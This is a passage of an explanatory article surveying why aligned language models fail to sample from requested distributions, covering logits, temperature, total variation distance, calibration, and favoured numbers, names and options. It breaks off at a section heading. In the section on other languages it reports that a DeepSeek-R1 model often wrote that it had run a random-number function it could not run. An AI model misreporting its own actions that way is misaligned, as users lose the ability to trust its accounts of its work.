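# Why aligned language models fail to sample from the distributions they are asked for

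## What it means for a language model to sample from a distribution

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Sampling from a probability distribution means picking outcomes at random so that each occurs with its stated probability. A coin with a 70% chance of heads, for example, should land heads about 70 times in 100, in no predictable order. Many uses of language models depend on this kind of sampling. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) lists simulating survey respondents, choosing actions under a stated policy, and making up names, numbers or coin flips.

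Widely used chat models are bad at sampling from a requested distribution. Given the same request repeatedly, they tend to return one answer (commonly 42 or 7 when the request is for a number), even though they can often describe the distribution quite accurately. Discussions often conflate three questions: whether a model can describe the right distribution, whether the probabilities it puts on its own answers match that distribution, and whether repeated draws are independent of each other. The independence of the draws depends on how someone collects them as well as on the model.

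### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user types "flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and reply with one word." The requested probabilities, 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails, are the *target distribution*. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and from this sequence the model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so for "heads" to get 0.7 and "tails" 0.3, the logit for "heads" must exceed the logit for "tails" by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

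The same prompt yields the same probabilities every time, apart from rounding. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) ran identical models on two machines with different number formats, and the most likely answer agreed in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. The randomness comes from the decoder, the part of the software that picks the next token. It takes a number between 0 and 1 from an ordinary pseudorandom generator and outputs "heads" if the number is below 0.7. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle until the decoder draws a token that ends the reply. A parser, which can be a few lines of code, then reads the outcome from the finished reply.

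A language model can sample from a distribution even though its neural network is a deterministic function. As Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the model only has to supply the right probabilities, because the decoder supplies the randomness.

Several replies can state the same outcome. "Heads", "heads." and "It landed on heads" all count as heads, so the quantity to compare with the target is the total probability of every reply that the parser reads as heads. In the notation of Arabi and colleagues, with $P(y)$ the probability of a whole reply $y$ and $\varphi$ the parser,

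$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\ \varphi(y) = x} P(y).$$

The *outcome distribution* $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible final answer from the model under a fixed prompt and decoding setting. *Sampling fidelity* is how closely $\pi$ matches the target distribution.

For short answers, one can compute the outcome distribution directly instead of estimating it from draws, as Ansari did for random integers. The probability of the answer "17" is the product of its token probabilities times the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping factor, the probability of "1" would include every reply that continues to "17". Most tokenisers also treat "17" with and without a leading space as different tokens, so the calculation has to add the probabilities of both. The sum over all the valid integers, which Ansari calls the valid mass, is the probability that the model gives a usable answer.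 Among the tuned models that Ansari kept for the range 1 to 30, it ran from 0.211 to almost 1, so a model's apparent spread over the integers, good or bad, can reflect only about a fifth of its replies.

Computing the exact outcome distribution is infeasible for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the distribution is a sum over every chain of reasoning the model could produce. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins its reply with a block of reasoning with probability 0.99965, so the reply almost never starts with a digit. Ansari switched the reasoning off for these models. Anyone who leaves it on has to estimate the distribution by drawing many replies and counting the outcomes.

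### What temperature and top-p can change

Users and developers can adjust the decoder. *Temperature*, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A model that simulates the 70/30 coin exactly at $T = 1$ will produce heads 84% of the time at $T = 0.5$, about 60% at $T = 2$, and 100% at $T = 0$, where the decoder always takes the most likely token. A figure for sampling fidelity therefore means little without the temperature. For answers of several tokens, temperature rescales the probabilities at each position separately, so one cannot get the probability of "17" at a new temperature by rescaling its old probability as a whole.

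*Top-p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the others and rescales what remains. Top-k does the same with a fixed number of tokens. With top-p at 0.95, a coin that should land heads 96% of the time never lands tails, because the probability of heads alone exceeds 0.95.

These settings explain little of the repetition. In Ansari's data for the integers 1 to 30, turning on top-p at 0.95 moved the distribution further from uniform by a median of 0.035, on a scale (defined below) that runs almost to 1. Raising the temperature helps only when the sole error in the model's probabilities is that they are too sharp, and sometimes they are too sharp for it to correct. Jang and colleagues read the logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o for a 70/30 choice between two options and found a gap of 14.75 nats, where 0.85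 would have been right. With that gap, the less likely option comes up about 4 times in 10 million draws at a temperature of 1, and about 6 times in 10,000 at a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows. Getting the right odds would take a temperature near 17, which would also raise the probability of every irrelevant token in the vocabulary.

Temperature also cannot change how outcomes rank by probability. Arabi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, puts probability 0.678 on heads when asked for a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. Raising the temperature can bring that down toward 0.5 but not below it. On a more varied set of 100 targets, they used the correct distribution to pick the best temperature for each target, and this still removed only 19% of the error.

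### Base models and aligned models

A chat model's probabilities come from training, which developers do in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the result is called a *base model*. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If 70% of the continuations of some passage are "heads", the model minimises its average loss by giving "heads" a probability of 0.7.

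*Post-training* turns the base model into an *aligned model*, which many papers call "instruction-tuned" or "instruct". The stages described here follow a common order, used for OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every intermediate version. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares the four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training with the same cross-entropy loss on examples of instructions and good responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grade may come from a second model trained on human preferences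 (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) or, as in the last stage of OLMo-2, from an automatic check such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

These objectives have very different effects on a coin flip. A scorer that grades one reply at a time cannot detect whether the flips are fair, since heads and tails are both valid replies. If it grades "heads" even slightly higher, the policy with the highest reward is to always answer "heads". Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model, which weakens the push toward "heads" without reversing it. Jang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring replies in groups, though they did not test this.

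### Measuring the distance from the target

Experimenters collect draws in two ways. *Separate calls* put the request in a fresh conversation each time, so no draw can affect another. A *single-reply list* asks for many draws in one response, so the model produces each draw with the earlier ones in its context. Separate calls with the same prompt are independent because each uses the same fixed probabilities and a new random number. A model that answers "heads" in all 200 separate calls is still making independent draws, but from the wrong distribution.

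The usual yardstick for the error is the *total variation (TV) distance*. For an observed distribution $p$ and a target $q$ it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

Suppose a request assigns three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the model gives them with frequencies of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The absolute differences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and the TV distance is half their sum, or 0.30. This means that 30 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the requested proportions. TV distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no outcomes. For a uniform target over $N$ outcomes, the largest possible distance is $1 - 1/N$, which occurs when the model always gives the same answer.

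Raw TV has a trap in it. A finite number of draws almost never reproduces the target exactly, so even a perfect sampler, one that draws from precisely the right distribution, scores above zero. With 200 flips of a fair coin its expected TV is about 0.03. With 200 draws from the integers 1 to 100 it is about 0.27, because each integer should appear twice and many appear once, four times or never. A score of 0.27 thus means a badly biased coin in one experiment and flawless sampling in another. The binomial distribution gives the size of this noise floor:

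| Expected TV of a perfect sampler | 200 draws | 500 draws | 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Integers 1 to 10 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Integers 1 to 100 | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.056 |

The floor shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. For the integers 1 to 100, it takes about 20,000 draws to reach the same floor that a coin reaches in 200 flips. Arabi and colleagues prove more generally that, for $n$ draws from a target distribution $q$ in which no possible outcome has a probability below $1/n$, the floor lies between $\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n}}\sum_x\sqrt{q(x)(1-q(x))}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ times that amount.

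Their remedy is *excess TV*, the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. In the three-option example, the floor at 200 draws is about 0.04, which leaves an excess of 0.26. Excess TV makes different targets more comparable, but not perfectly. A model that always answers 42 has a TV of exactly 0.99 from the uniform distribution on 1 to 100, with no sampling noise, but subtracting the floor for 200 draws lowers its score to 0.72. Excess TV can also be negative. Two hundred coin flips that alternate strictly between heads and tails have a TV of 0, which is below a perfect sampler's average, and an excess of −0.03. TV measures only proportions, so it does not reflect how predictable the order of the flips was.

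When a model's outcome distribution can be computed exactly, the measured error no longer includes noise from finite sampling, but it can still be large. Arabi and colleagues computed the distributions for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes and found a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.37 for their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A *chi-square test* checks whether a perfect sampler could plausibly have produced the observed counts by luck, which TV does not. The chi-square statistic is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. For a fair coin, 110 heads in 200 flips give a TV of 0.05 and a chi-square of 2, which a fair coin matches or exceeds about one time in six. With 11,000 heads in 20,000 flips, the TV is still 0.05, but the chi-square is 200, which is far too large to attribute to luck.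 With enough draws, however, the test rejects a model even for a bias too small to matter. Its standard tables also become unreliable when the expected counts are very small, as with 200 draws over 100 integers. This hardly matters for the results on language models, because the deviations are so large. On this task, Jang and colleagues obtained a chi-square of 11,971 for GPT-4o, while a perfect sampler averages 99.

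### Sampling fidelity and confidence calibration

Jang and colleagues sum up their result as "The failure is calibration, not randomness", but most of the literature uses "calibration" in a different sense. There it usually means *confidence calibration*, the agreement between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A calibrated model gets 70% of the questions right on which it is 70% confident.

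A model's confidence can be a number it states in words or a probability calculated from its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used the second measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This distribution over answers is the same mathematical object as the outcome distribution defined above, and only the standard of comparison differs. Confidence calibration compares the top answer's share with how often that answer is correct across many questions, whereas sampling fidelity compares the whole distribution with the odds in a single request, where no answer is correct.

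A model can be well calibrated and still sample poorly, as the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, shows. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands of similar confidence. The error on 22,267 factual queries was 0.018, close to ideal. But when Jang and colleagues asked the same base model to choose among five options with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, it missed the target by a TV of 0.33, compared with a noise floor of about 0.04. The aligned version showed the reverse pattern on one request. Its calibration error was 0.262, yet it came within 0.02 of the target on a 70/30 choice, which is as close as 200 draws can show. That result may be partly luck, since the same aligned model missed a fair coin by 0.41.

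The two properties share some history. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made them worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, even where accuracy improves, and attributes it partly to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found a calibration error of about 25% on medical exam questions for a Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT and DPO, and about 21% for GPT-4o. Adjusting the confidences with a base model as a reference cut these errors to about 5% and 7%.

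Nakkiran and colleagues offer a newer explanation for why pretraining produces calibrated models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its cross-entropy loss by shifting some probability away from its favourite answers, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is possible. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and support the assumption with partial proofs and more than 650 evaluations of models from four families. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those under a billion parameters, while many aligned models were overconfident. In one lineage built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits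 their explanation, since SFT still minimizes cross-entropy loss and DPO does not.

This suggests that the training objective is more responsible than post-training as such. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this with an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. A further round of SFT brought the model's calibration error to 0.034, whereas RL and DPO on the same data left its confidence a weaker guide to which answers were right. According to the survey of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are correct. The same survey reports that the confidence aligned models state in words tends to be better calibrated than their answer probabilities, which resembles the gap between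 describing a distribution and drawing from it.

A model can also lose calibration by spreading its answers too widely. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct but had only a weak plurality, so the models counted as underconfident.

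## Asking for a random number, letter or name

The simplest requests for randomness ask for one of a set of options without stating odds, so the target is a uniform distribution. Jang and colleagues sent GPT-4o five requests of this kind, each 200 times in separate calls at a temperature of 1. The model answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% when asked for one from 1 to 10. It gave G in 47% of calls when asked for a letter of the alphabet, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin.

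When the requests for integers and letters were repeated with an instruction not to pick the model's favourite, GPT-4o always complied but then favoured another answer.

| Request | Favourite | Different answers in 200 calls | New favourite after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 15 of 100 | 37 (52%) |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 4 of 10 | 3 (71%) |
| Letter from A to Z | G (47%) | 16 of 26 | K (16%) |
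| Coin flip | heads (85%) | 2 of 2 | not tested |

A perfect sampler would return about 87 different integers in 200 draws from 1 to 100. GPT-4o returned 15, and the 85 missing integers alone make its TV distance from uniform at least 0.85. With 42 ruled out, the distance was still 0.85. GPT-4o may pick 42 because it is famous as the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but that doesn't explain why its answers are so concentrated, since they stay concentrated without 42. The letters did spread out after G was banned, but their TV distance was 0.49, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.14.

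The fifth request was for a decimal between 0 and 1. The answers clustered around the middle, all between 0.27 and 0.76. Their standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

The most common answer differs between models. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89%. DeepSeek V3.2 was less concentrated, and its most common answer, 1, appeared in 33% of calls. GPT-5.4 came closest to uniform, with 59 different integers, but its most common answer, 73, still appeared in 11% of calls, eleven times the 1% expected from uniform sampling.

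### Computing the distribution instead of sampling it

Two hundred calls are enough to find a favourite, but they cannot show whether a model avoids 30 and prefers 31, because a perfect sampler would return each of them only about twice. Ansari got around this by using open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read, and calculating the chance of every integer from 1 to $N$. With $\mathcal{T}(n)$ the two spellings of the integer $n$ (with and without a leading space), the calculation is

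$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}(n)} \Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big]\, P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v), \qquad P_{\text{cond}}(n) = \frac{P(n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} P(m)}.$$

The second formula divides by the valid mass so that the probabilities add up to 1. A model counts as having stopped when its next token ends the reply or starts a new line. For example, suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and starts with "1" with probability 0.30. After that digit it stops 5% of the time and writes "7" 50% of the time, and after "17" it always stops. The answer 1 then has probability 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, and 17 has probability 0.30 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.15. Without the stop factor, 1 would get the full 0.30, which includes replies that continue to 17 or another number starting with 1.

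The method leaves out replies that wrap the number in a sentence. It also misses some spellings of the number itself. A model whose tokenizer has a single token for "17" can also produce it as "1" followed by "7", and Ansari did not score such spellings, so each $P(n)$ is a lower bound. Treating a new line as a stop can have the opposite effect, because it counts a reply as a bare number even when a chat model would have gone on to write more. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 ordinary samples from Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most likely integer, 15, had a calculated probability of 0.579 and a frequency of 0.587 in the samples. The two figures agree well, but the check covered only one model under one setting.

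### Which numbers aligned models pick and avoid

Ansari applied the method to 18 families of open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, using five ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. Because a base model may not follow instructions, Ansari gave the base models two worked examples of a question with a numerical answer. For the aligned models, Ansari began the reply with "Answer: ", a technique called prefilling, so that a number should come next. The comparison between base and aligned versions covers 15 of the 17 families that had both. It excludes the other two because Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never stopped after the number and the aligned Gemma 2 2B gave a bare integer less than 3% of the time.

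In all 15 remaining pairs, the aligned model was further from uniform than its base model. For the integers 1 to 30, the smallest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose total variation (TV) distance from uniform rose from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in gemma-3-4b, where it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum possible of 0.967. With the reply prefilled, the aligned gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Its base model gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below the uniform probability of 0.033.

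Alignment training raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs of base and aligned models and lowered it in five. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the base model favoured 17, with a probability of 0.178, but the aligned model almost never picks it and gives 15 in 99.3% of its answers. Training made every model's answers more concentrated, but the base model's favourite was a poor guide to which number the aligned model would favour.

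The most common answers match across models only when there are few numbers to choose from. The table counts 33 set-ups, each an aligned model with or without the prefilled reply.

| Range | Most common favourite | Set-ups with that favourite | Median TV, base | Median TV, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
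| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Above 10, no integer is the favourite in more than 42% of set-ups. People also pick 7 more often than any other digit, and Peter West and Christopher Potts reported in 2025 that aligned models overproduce it.

The models are much more alike in which numbers they avoid. Base models return multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform distribution would. Aligned models return them at 6% of that rate for the integers 1 to 30, and almost never for 1 to 100. The result for 1 to 100 is better supported, because the one for 1 to 30 rests on only two multiples, 10 and 20, once the endpoint is excluded. Base models already return the endpoints, 1 and $N$, at only 30% to 60% of the rate for the numbers between them, and in aligned models the median rate is below 0.1%.

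Not every aligned model avoids the endpoints. In the test by Jang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 chose 1, the lower endpoint, most often. Ansari tested only small models, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

A preference for odd numbers is harder to establish. No multiple of 10 is odd, so a model that avoids round numbers will favour odd ones. And in the range 1–5, 3 is the only odd number between the endpoints, so a count of odd answers mostly measures how often the model answers 3. Ansari therefore removed the multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's most frequent answer before comparing odd with even. For 1 to 100, odd numbers still came out ahead in 27 of the 33 set-ups. For 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, they did so in 21, which could easily be chance.

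Exact probabilities also make it possible to measure the model's effect separately from the decoder's, while a count of sampled answers combines the two. On the integers 1 to 30, the median effect of top-p was 0.035, compared with a difference of about 0.54 between the median base and aligned models. At a temperature of 1, the largest effect of top-p on any model was 0.082. The one larger effect was in Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, where top-p raised the probability of the favourite from 0.58 to 0.80 on one machine and to 0.68 on the other. The results varied between machines because small rounding differences changed which integers fell below the cutoff. For the other models, almost all of the concentration is already in the probabilities that the decoder receives.

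Ansari gave the base and aligned models different prompts, so the change between them may not be entirely due to training. Ansari also used only one wording, in English. For open models, Ansari proposes rescaling the probabilities over the valid integers and sampling from the result. This prevents unusable replies but keeps the bias, so the aligned gemma-3-4b would still answer 17. For closed models, Ansari recommends using an external random-number generator, which does solve the problem.

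### Other languages and temperatures

In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) ran an earlier test that used sampled answers and also varied the language of the prompt. The test asked six models for numbers in three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. The models were Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and four smaller ones run on a local computer. As in Ansari's data, the usual answers were 3 for the range 1–5 and 7 for 1–10.

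The language of the prompt could change these biases. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English call for the range 1–10, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. For 1–5, asking in Japanese changed its most common answer from 3 to 1, another exception to the avoidance of endpoints. Llama 3.1 chose 8 more often than 7 in Chinese and Russian. Coronado-Blázquez takes these shifts as evidence that the biases come from the training text in each language. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it without access to that text.

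When models were asked for a number in the range 1–100, raising the temperature made the answers of Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini more varied, but those of Llama 3.1 and Mistral hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 2. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o-mini also added nonsense after the number in 10–15% of calls. Making more calls produced few new answers. At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave 8 different integers in 100 calls and 10 in 1,000.

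One of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about 60% of calls it proposed physical methods such as dice or coins, and about as often it proposed a Python random-number function. It could not run code, but it often wrote that it had. It sometimes went through more than 30 candidate numbers, and its final answer often differed from the number its reasoning had settled on. Even with all this reasoning, its answers were only slightly more varied than those of the best of the other models.

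The two studies disagree about how 42 ranks among the numbers that models choose from 1 to 100. Coronado-Blázquez lists 37, 47 and 73 as the most popular answers. In Ansari's data, 42 is the favourite in 13 of 33 set-ups, 73 in 6, 47 in 2 and 37 in 1. Ansari says that the earlier study does not report 42, but Coronado-Blázquez does name it as the one popular choice that is not a prime number. The disagreement could come from the choice of models, since the studies share only Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, or from the choice of languages, since one study pooled seven and the other used only English.

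Earlier informal tests had found the same favourites. In October 2023 LenioLabs reported that GPT-3.5 chose 42 most often. In 2024 Gramener, a data-analytics company, asked three models for a number from 0 to 100 and published the results as *LLMs have favorites numbers*. GPT-3.5 Turbo now chose 47 most often, while Claude 3 Haiku chose 42 and Gemini 1.0 Pro chose 72. All three rarely gave single-digit numbers or repeated digits such as 33. Academic work on the problem goes back at least to 2023, when Aspen Hopkins, Alex Renda and Michael Carbin found that random numbers generated by language models did not reliably follow the requested distribution.

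### Random names

A request for a random name has no single correct distribution. The user might want every name to be equally likely, or each name to be as likely as it is common in the population. Either way, the user would have to decide which names count. TV distance requires a target distribution, so it can't be used here, but one can still measure how varied the answers are. The usual measure is *entropy*, $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, in bits. A distribution with entropy $H$ is as unpredictable as an even choice among $2^H$ options, so a model that always gives the same name has an entropy of 0, equivalent to choosing from one name.

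Smith's early 2026 essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* reports 37,500 requests to five of Anthropic's Claude models for a random male or female name. Marcus made up 23.6% of the male names and Amara 14.3% of the female ones. These shares probably understate how repetitive the models are with a plain request, because most of the prompts included random text that made the answers more varied. Without that text, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a plain request with Marcus 100 times out of 100.

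Claude Sonnet 4.5's names had an entropy of 4.47 bits, equivalent to choosing uniformly from about 22 names, male and female combined. Sonnet 4.6's and Opus 4.6's had around 6.3 bits, equivalent to about 79 names. Smith does not know whether the newer models' training or some other change caused the improvement.

Half of the prompts asked the model to consider names from any culture and any period of history, and to imagine them all as a uniform distribution. This more than doubled the number of different names overall, and names like Saoirse and Ekundayo replaced names like James and Emma. But Sonnet 4.5 switched to repeating a different name, and its answers became less varied. Its entropy fell from 3.9 bits to 3.1, equivalent to choosing uniformly among 9 names instead of 15, and Amara rose to 48% of its female names. When the prompt contained no random text, Sonnet 4.5 answered all 333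 requests for a female name with Amara.

The choice stays uneven when the user supplies the names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 responses from six models, which completed sentences by choosing between two first names. The pairs were matched to separate the effects of age and gender. Gender had the strongest influence on the choice, followed by age, popularity and race, and the size of the bias depended heavily on the sentence. The prompts did not ask for a random choice, so the results are better evidence of how a model chooses when nothing in the task favours either name than of how well it follows a request for randomness.

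### Choosing between listed options

When options have meanings, a repeated choice is hard to interpret because it could be the model's best answer. To investigate this, *B-score* (2025) takes an option's frequency across separate conversations and subtracts its frequency within one long conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. A high positive score marks an option that the model overuses only when it cannot see those answers. A score near zero is ambiguous, because the model may be choosing evenly or repeating the same option in both settings.

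Another way to test whether a choice is random is to swap the order of the options. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave ten open models questions with too little information for a correct answer, such as which of two people a school should hire. The models sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random. When a model wrote this under both orders of a question, the paper checked whether it chose the same person or group each time. Fair random choices should match 50% of the time. A model that always picks a particular group would score 100%, and one that always picks the first option would score 0%.

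On choices involving gender, they report 50 such rates, one for each of the ten models on each of five sets of questions. None is between 45% and 55%. Forty-five are higher, which suggests that the model prefers one of the groups (or, in some of the sets, the stereotypical option). The other five are lower, which suggests that listing order affects the choice. The order effect is clearest for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of ambiguous questions about stereotypes. Its agreement was 29%, so in 71% of the pairs it chose the same position on the list both times, which meant giving a different answer.

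They found these claims of randomness by searching for keywords, which they acknowledge is a brittle method, so they also ran a version that told the models to answer randomly. They measured the *parity gap*, the difference between how often a model picks each of two targets, averaged over both listing orders. They conclude that the instruction changed the models' behavior little, which is true of some models but not others. When the task was to say whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a gap of 98 percentage points without the instruction and 97 with it. But the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 85 to 15 on the same task, and from 65 to 3 on a set of stereotypical sentences. Two recent Qwen models also improved a great deal on the stereotypical sentences.

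Even a parity gap of zero does not show that a model is choosing at random. A model that always picks the first option has a gap of exactly zero, because it chooses each group half the time when averaged over the two orders. Agreement rates can also fail to reveal non-random choices. If a model always picks the woman when she comes first and half the time when she comes second, its two answers agree 50% of the time, as they would with a fair coin. Detecting these patterns requires separate frequencies for each order.

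## A coin with stated odds: describing the distribution and drawing from it

A model asked only to "pick a random number" might fail because nobody told it which distribution to use. Stating the odds in the request rules out this explanation. Jang and colleagues wrote seven requests that each specified a distribution over a few options and sent each one to GPT-4o 200 times in separate calls at a temperature of 1.

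| Requested distribution | GPT-4o's answers | TV distance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 in every call | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A in every call | 0.30 |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 5 in every call | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | the first in 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | the first in every call | 0.60 |
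| 1 to 5, all equally likely | one number in 94% | 0.74 |

If a model always gives the same answer, its TV distance is 1 minus that answer's target probability. GPT-4o did nearly the same thing each time, so the differences between the rows come mostly from the targets. A model that always gave the likelier answer on a 99/1 choice would score only 0.01, so a low TV distance on a lopsided target is weak evidence that a model is sampling at all.

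GPT-4o did take the odds into account. With no odds in the prompt, it chose A over B in all 200 calls. With 70% for B and 30% for A, it chose B in all 200. Similarly, when asked for a 50/50 split between 1 and 5, it never answered 2, 3 or 4, as the prompt required, but it never answered 5 either. Each reply can avoid 2, 3 and 4 on its own, but a 50/50 split requires the answers to vary across replies.

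Jang and colleagues repeated the seven requests with five other models, and the results varied more. On the 70/30 choice, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the likelier option every time, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 gave it 99% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave it in 83% of calls and GPT-5.4 in 77%, which is fairly close to the requested 70%. But GPT-5.4 did much worse with three options. It gave one option in 94.5% of calls, although no option should have appeared more than 50% of the time.

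### How the answer changes with the requested probability

The swap test compares only two settings of the odds. Yang and Zhang (2025) covered the range between them in *Failure to Mix*. They asked models to answer "1" with probability $p$ and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of $p$. If $r(p)$ is the share of calls that return "1", a perfect sampler has $r(p) = p$, which plots as a straight diagonal line.

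Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always answered "0" when $p$ was below 50% and "1" when it was above. At 45%, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2, the highest that Google's interface allows, had almost no effect. The other seven models' rate of "1" answers also jumped at 50%, although the published comparison of all eight covers only values of $p$ from 45% to 55%.

To put a number on this, Yang and Zhang take the area between the observed curve and the diagonal and multiply it by 4:

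$$S = 4\int_0^1 |r(p) - p|\,dp.$$

$S$ is 0 for a perfect sampler and 1 for a perfect step, because the step leaves two triangles, each with an area of 1/8. In a version of the test that asked for two answers in each reply, the first answer had an $S$ of 0.958.

When two options each have a stated probability of 50%, a model's choice depends on preferences unrelated to the odds. Yang and Zhang tested this with 11 pairs of words, each in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred "moon". Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first. But lowering the first word's probability from 50% to 49% was enough to override Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences, and the model stopped choosing that word in all 11 pairs.

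The order of the options can also matter when there are more than two. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked for a uniform choice from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, and "up" was chosen most often. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common choices became "left" and "right", which were now in the middle.

Models do not always give the most likely option, although the step might suggest that they do. Yang and Zhang tested five models with three options, fixing the probability of "1" at 40%, varying the probability of "2", and giving "0" the rest. With "2" at 10%, the most likely answer was "0", at 50%. One model answered "0" every time, another never did, and the others fell in between. When "2" had a probability between 20% and 40%, so that "1" was the most likely answer, all five models gave "1" nearly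 every time.

Some models follow the stated odds even less closely. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (covered in a later section), when the instructions gave an action a probability of 1%, Nvidia's Nemotron chose it in 56% of its immediate answers.

### The gap in the logits

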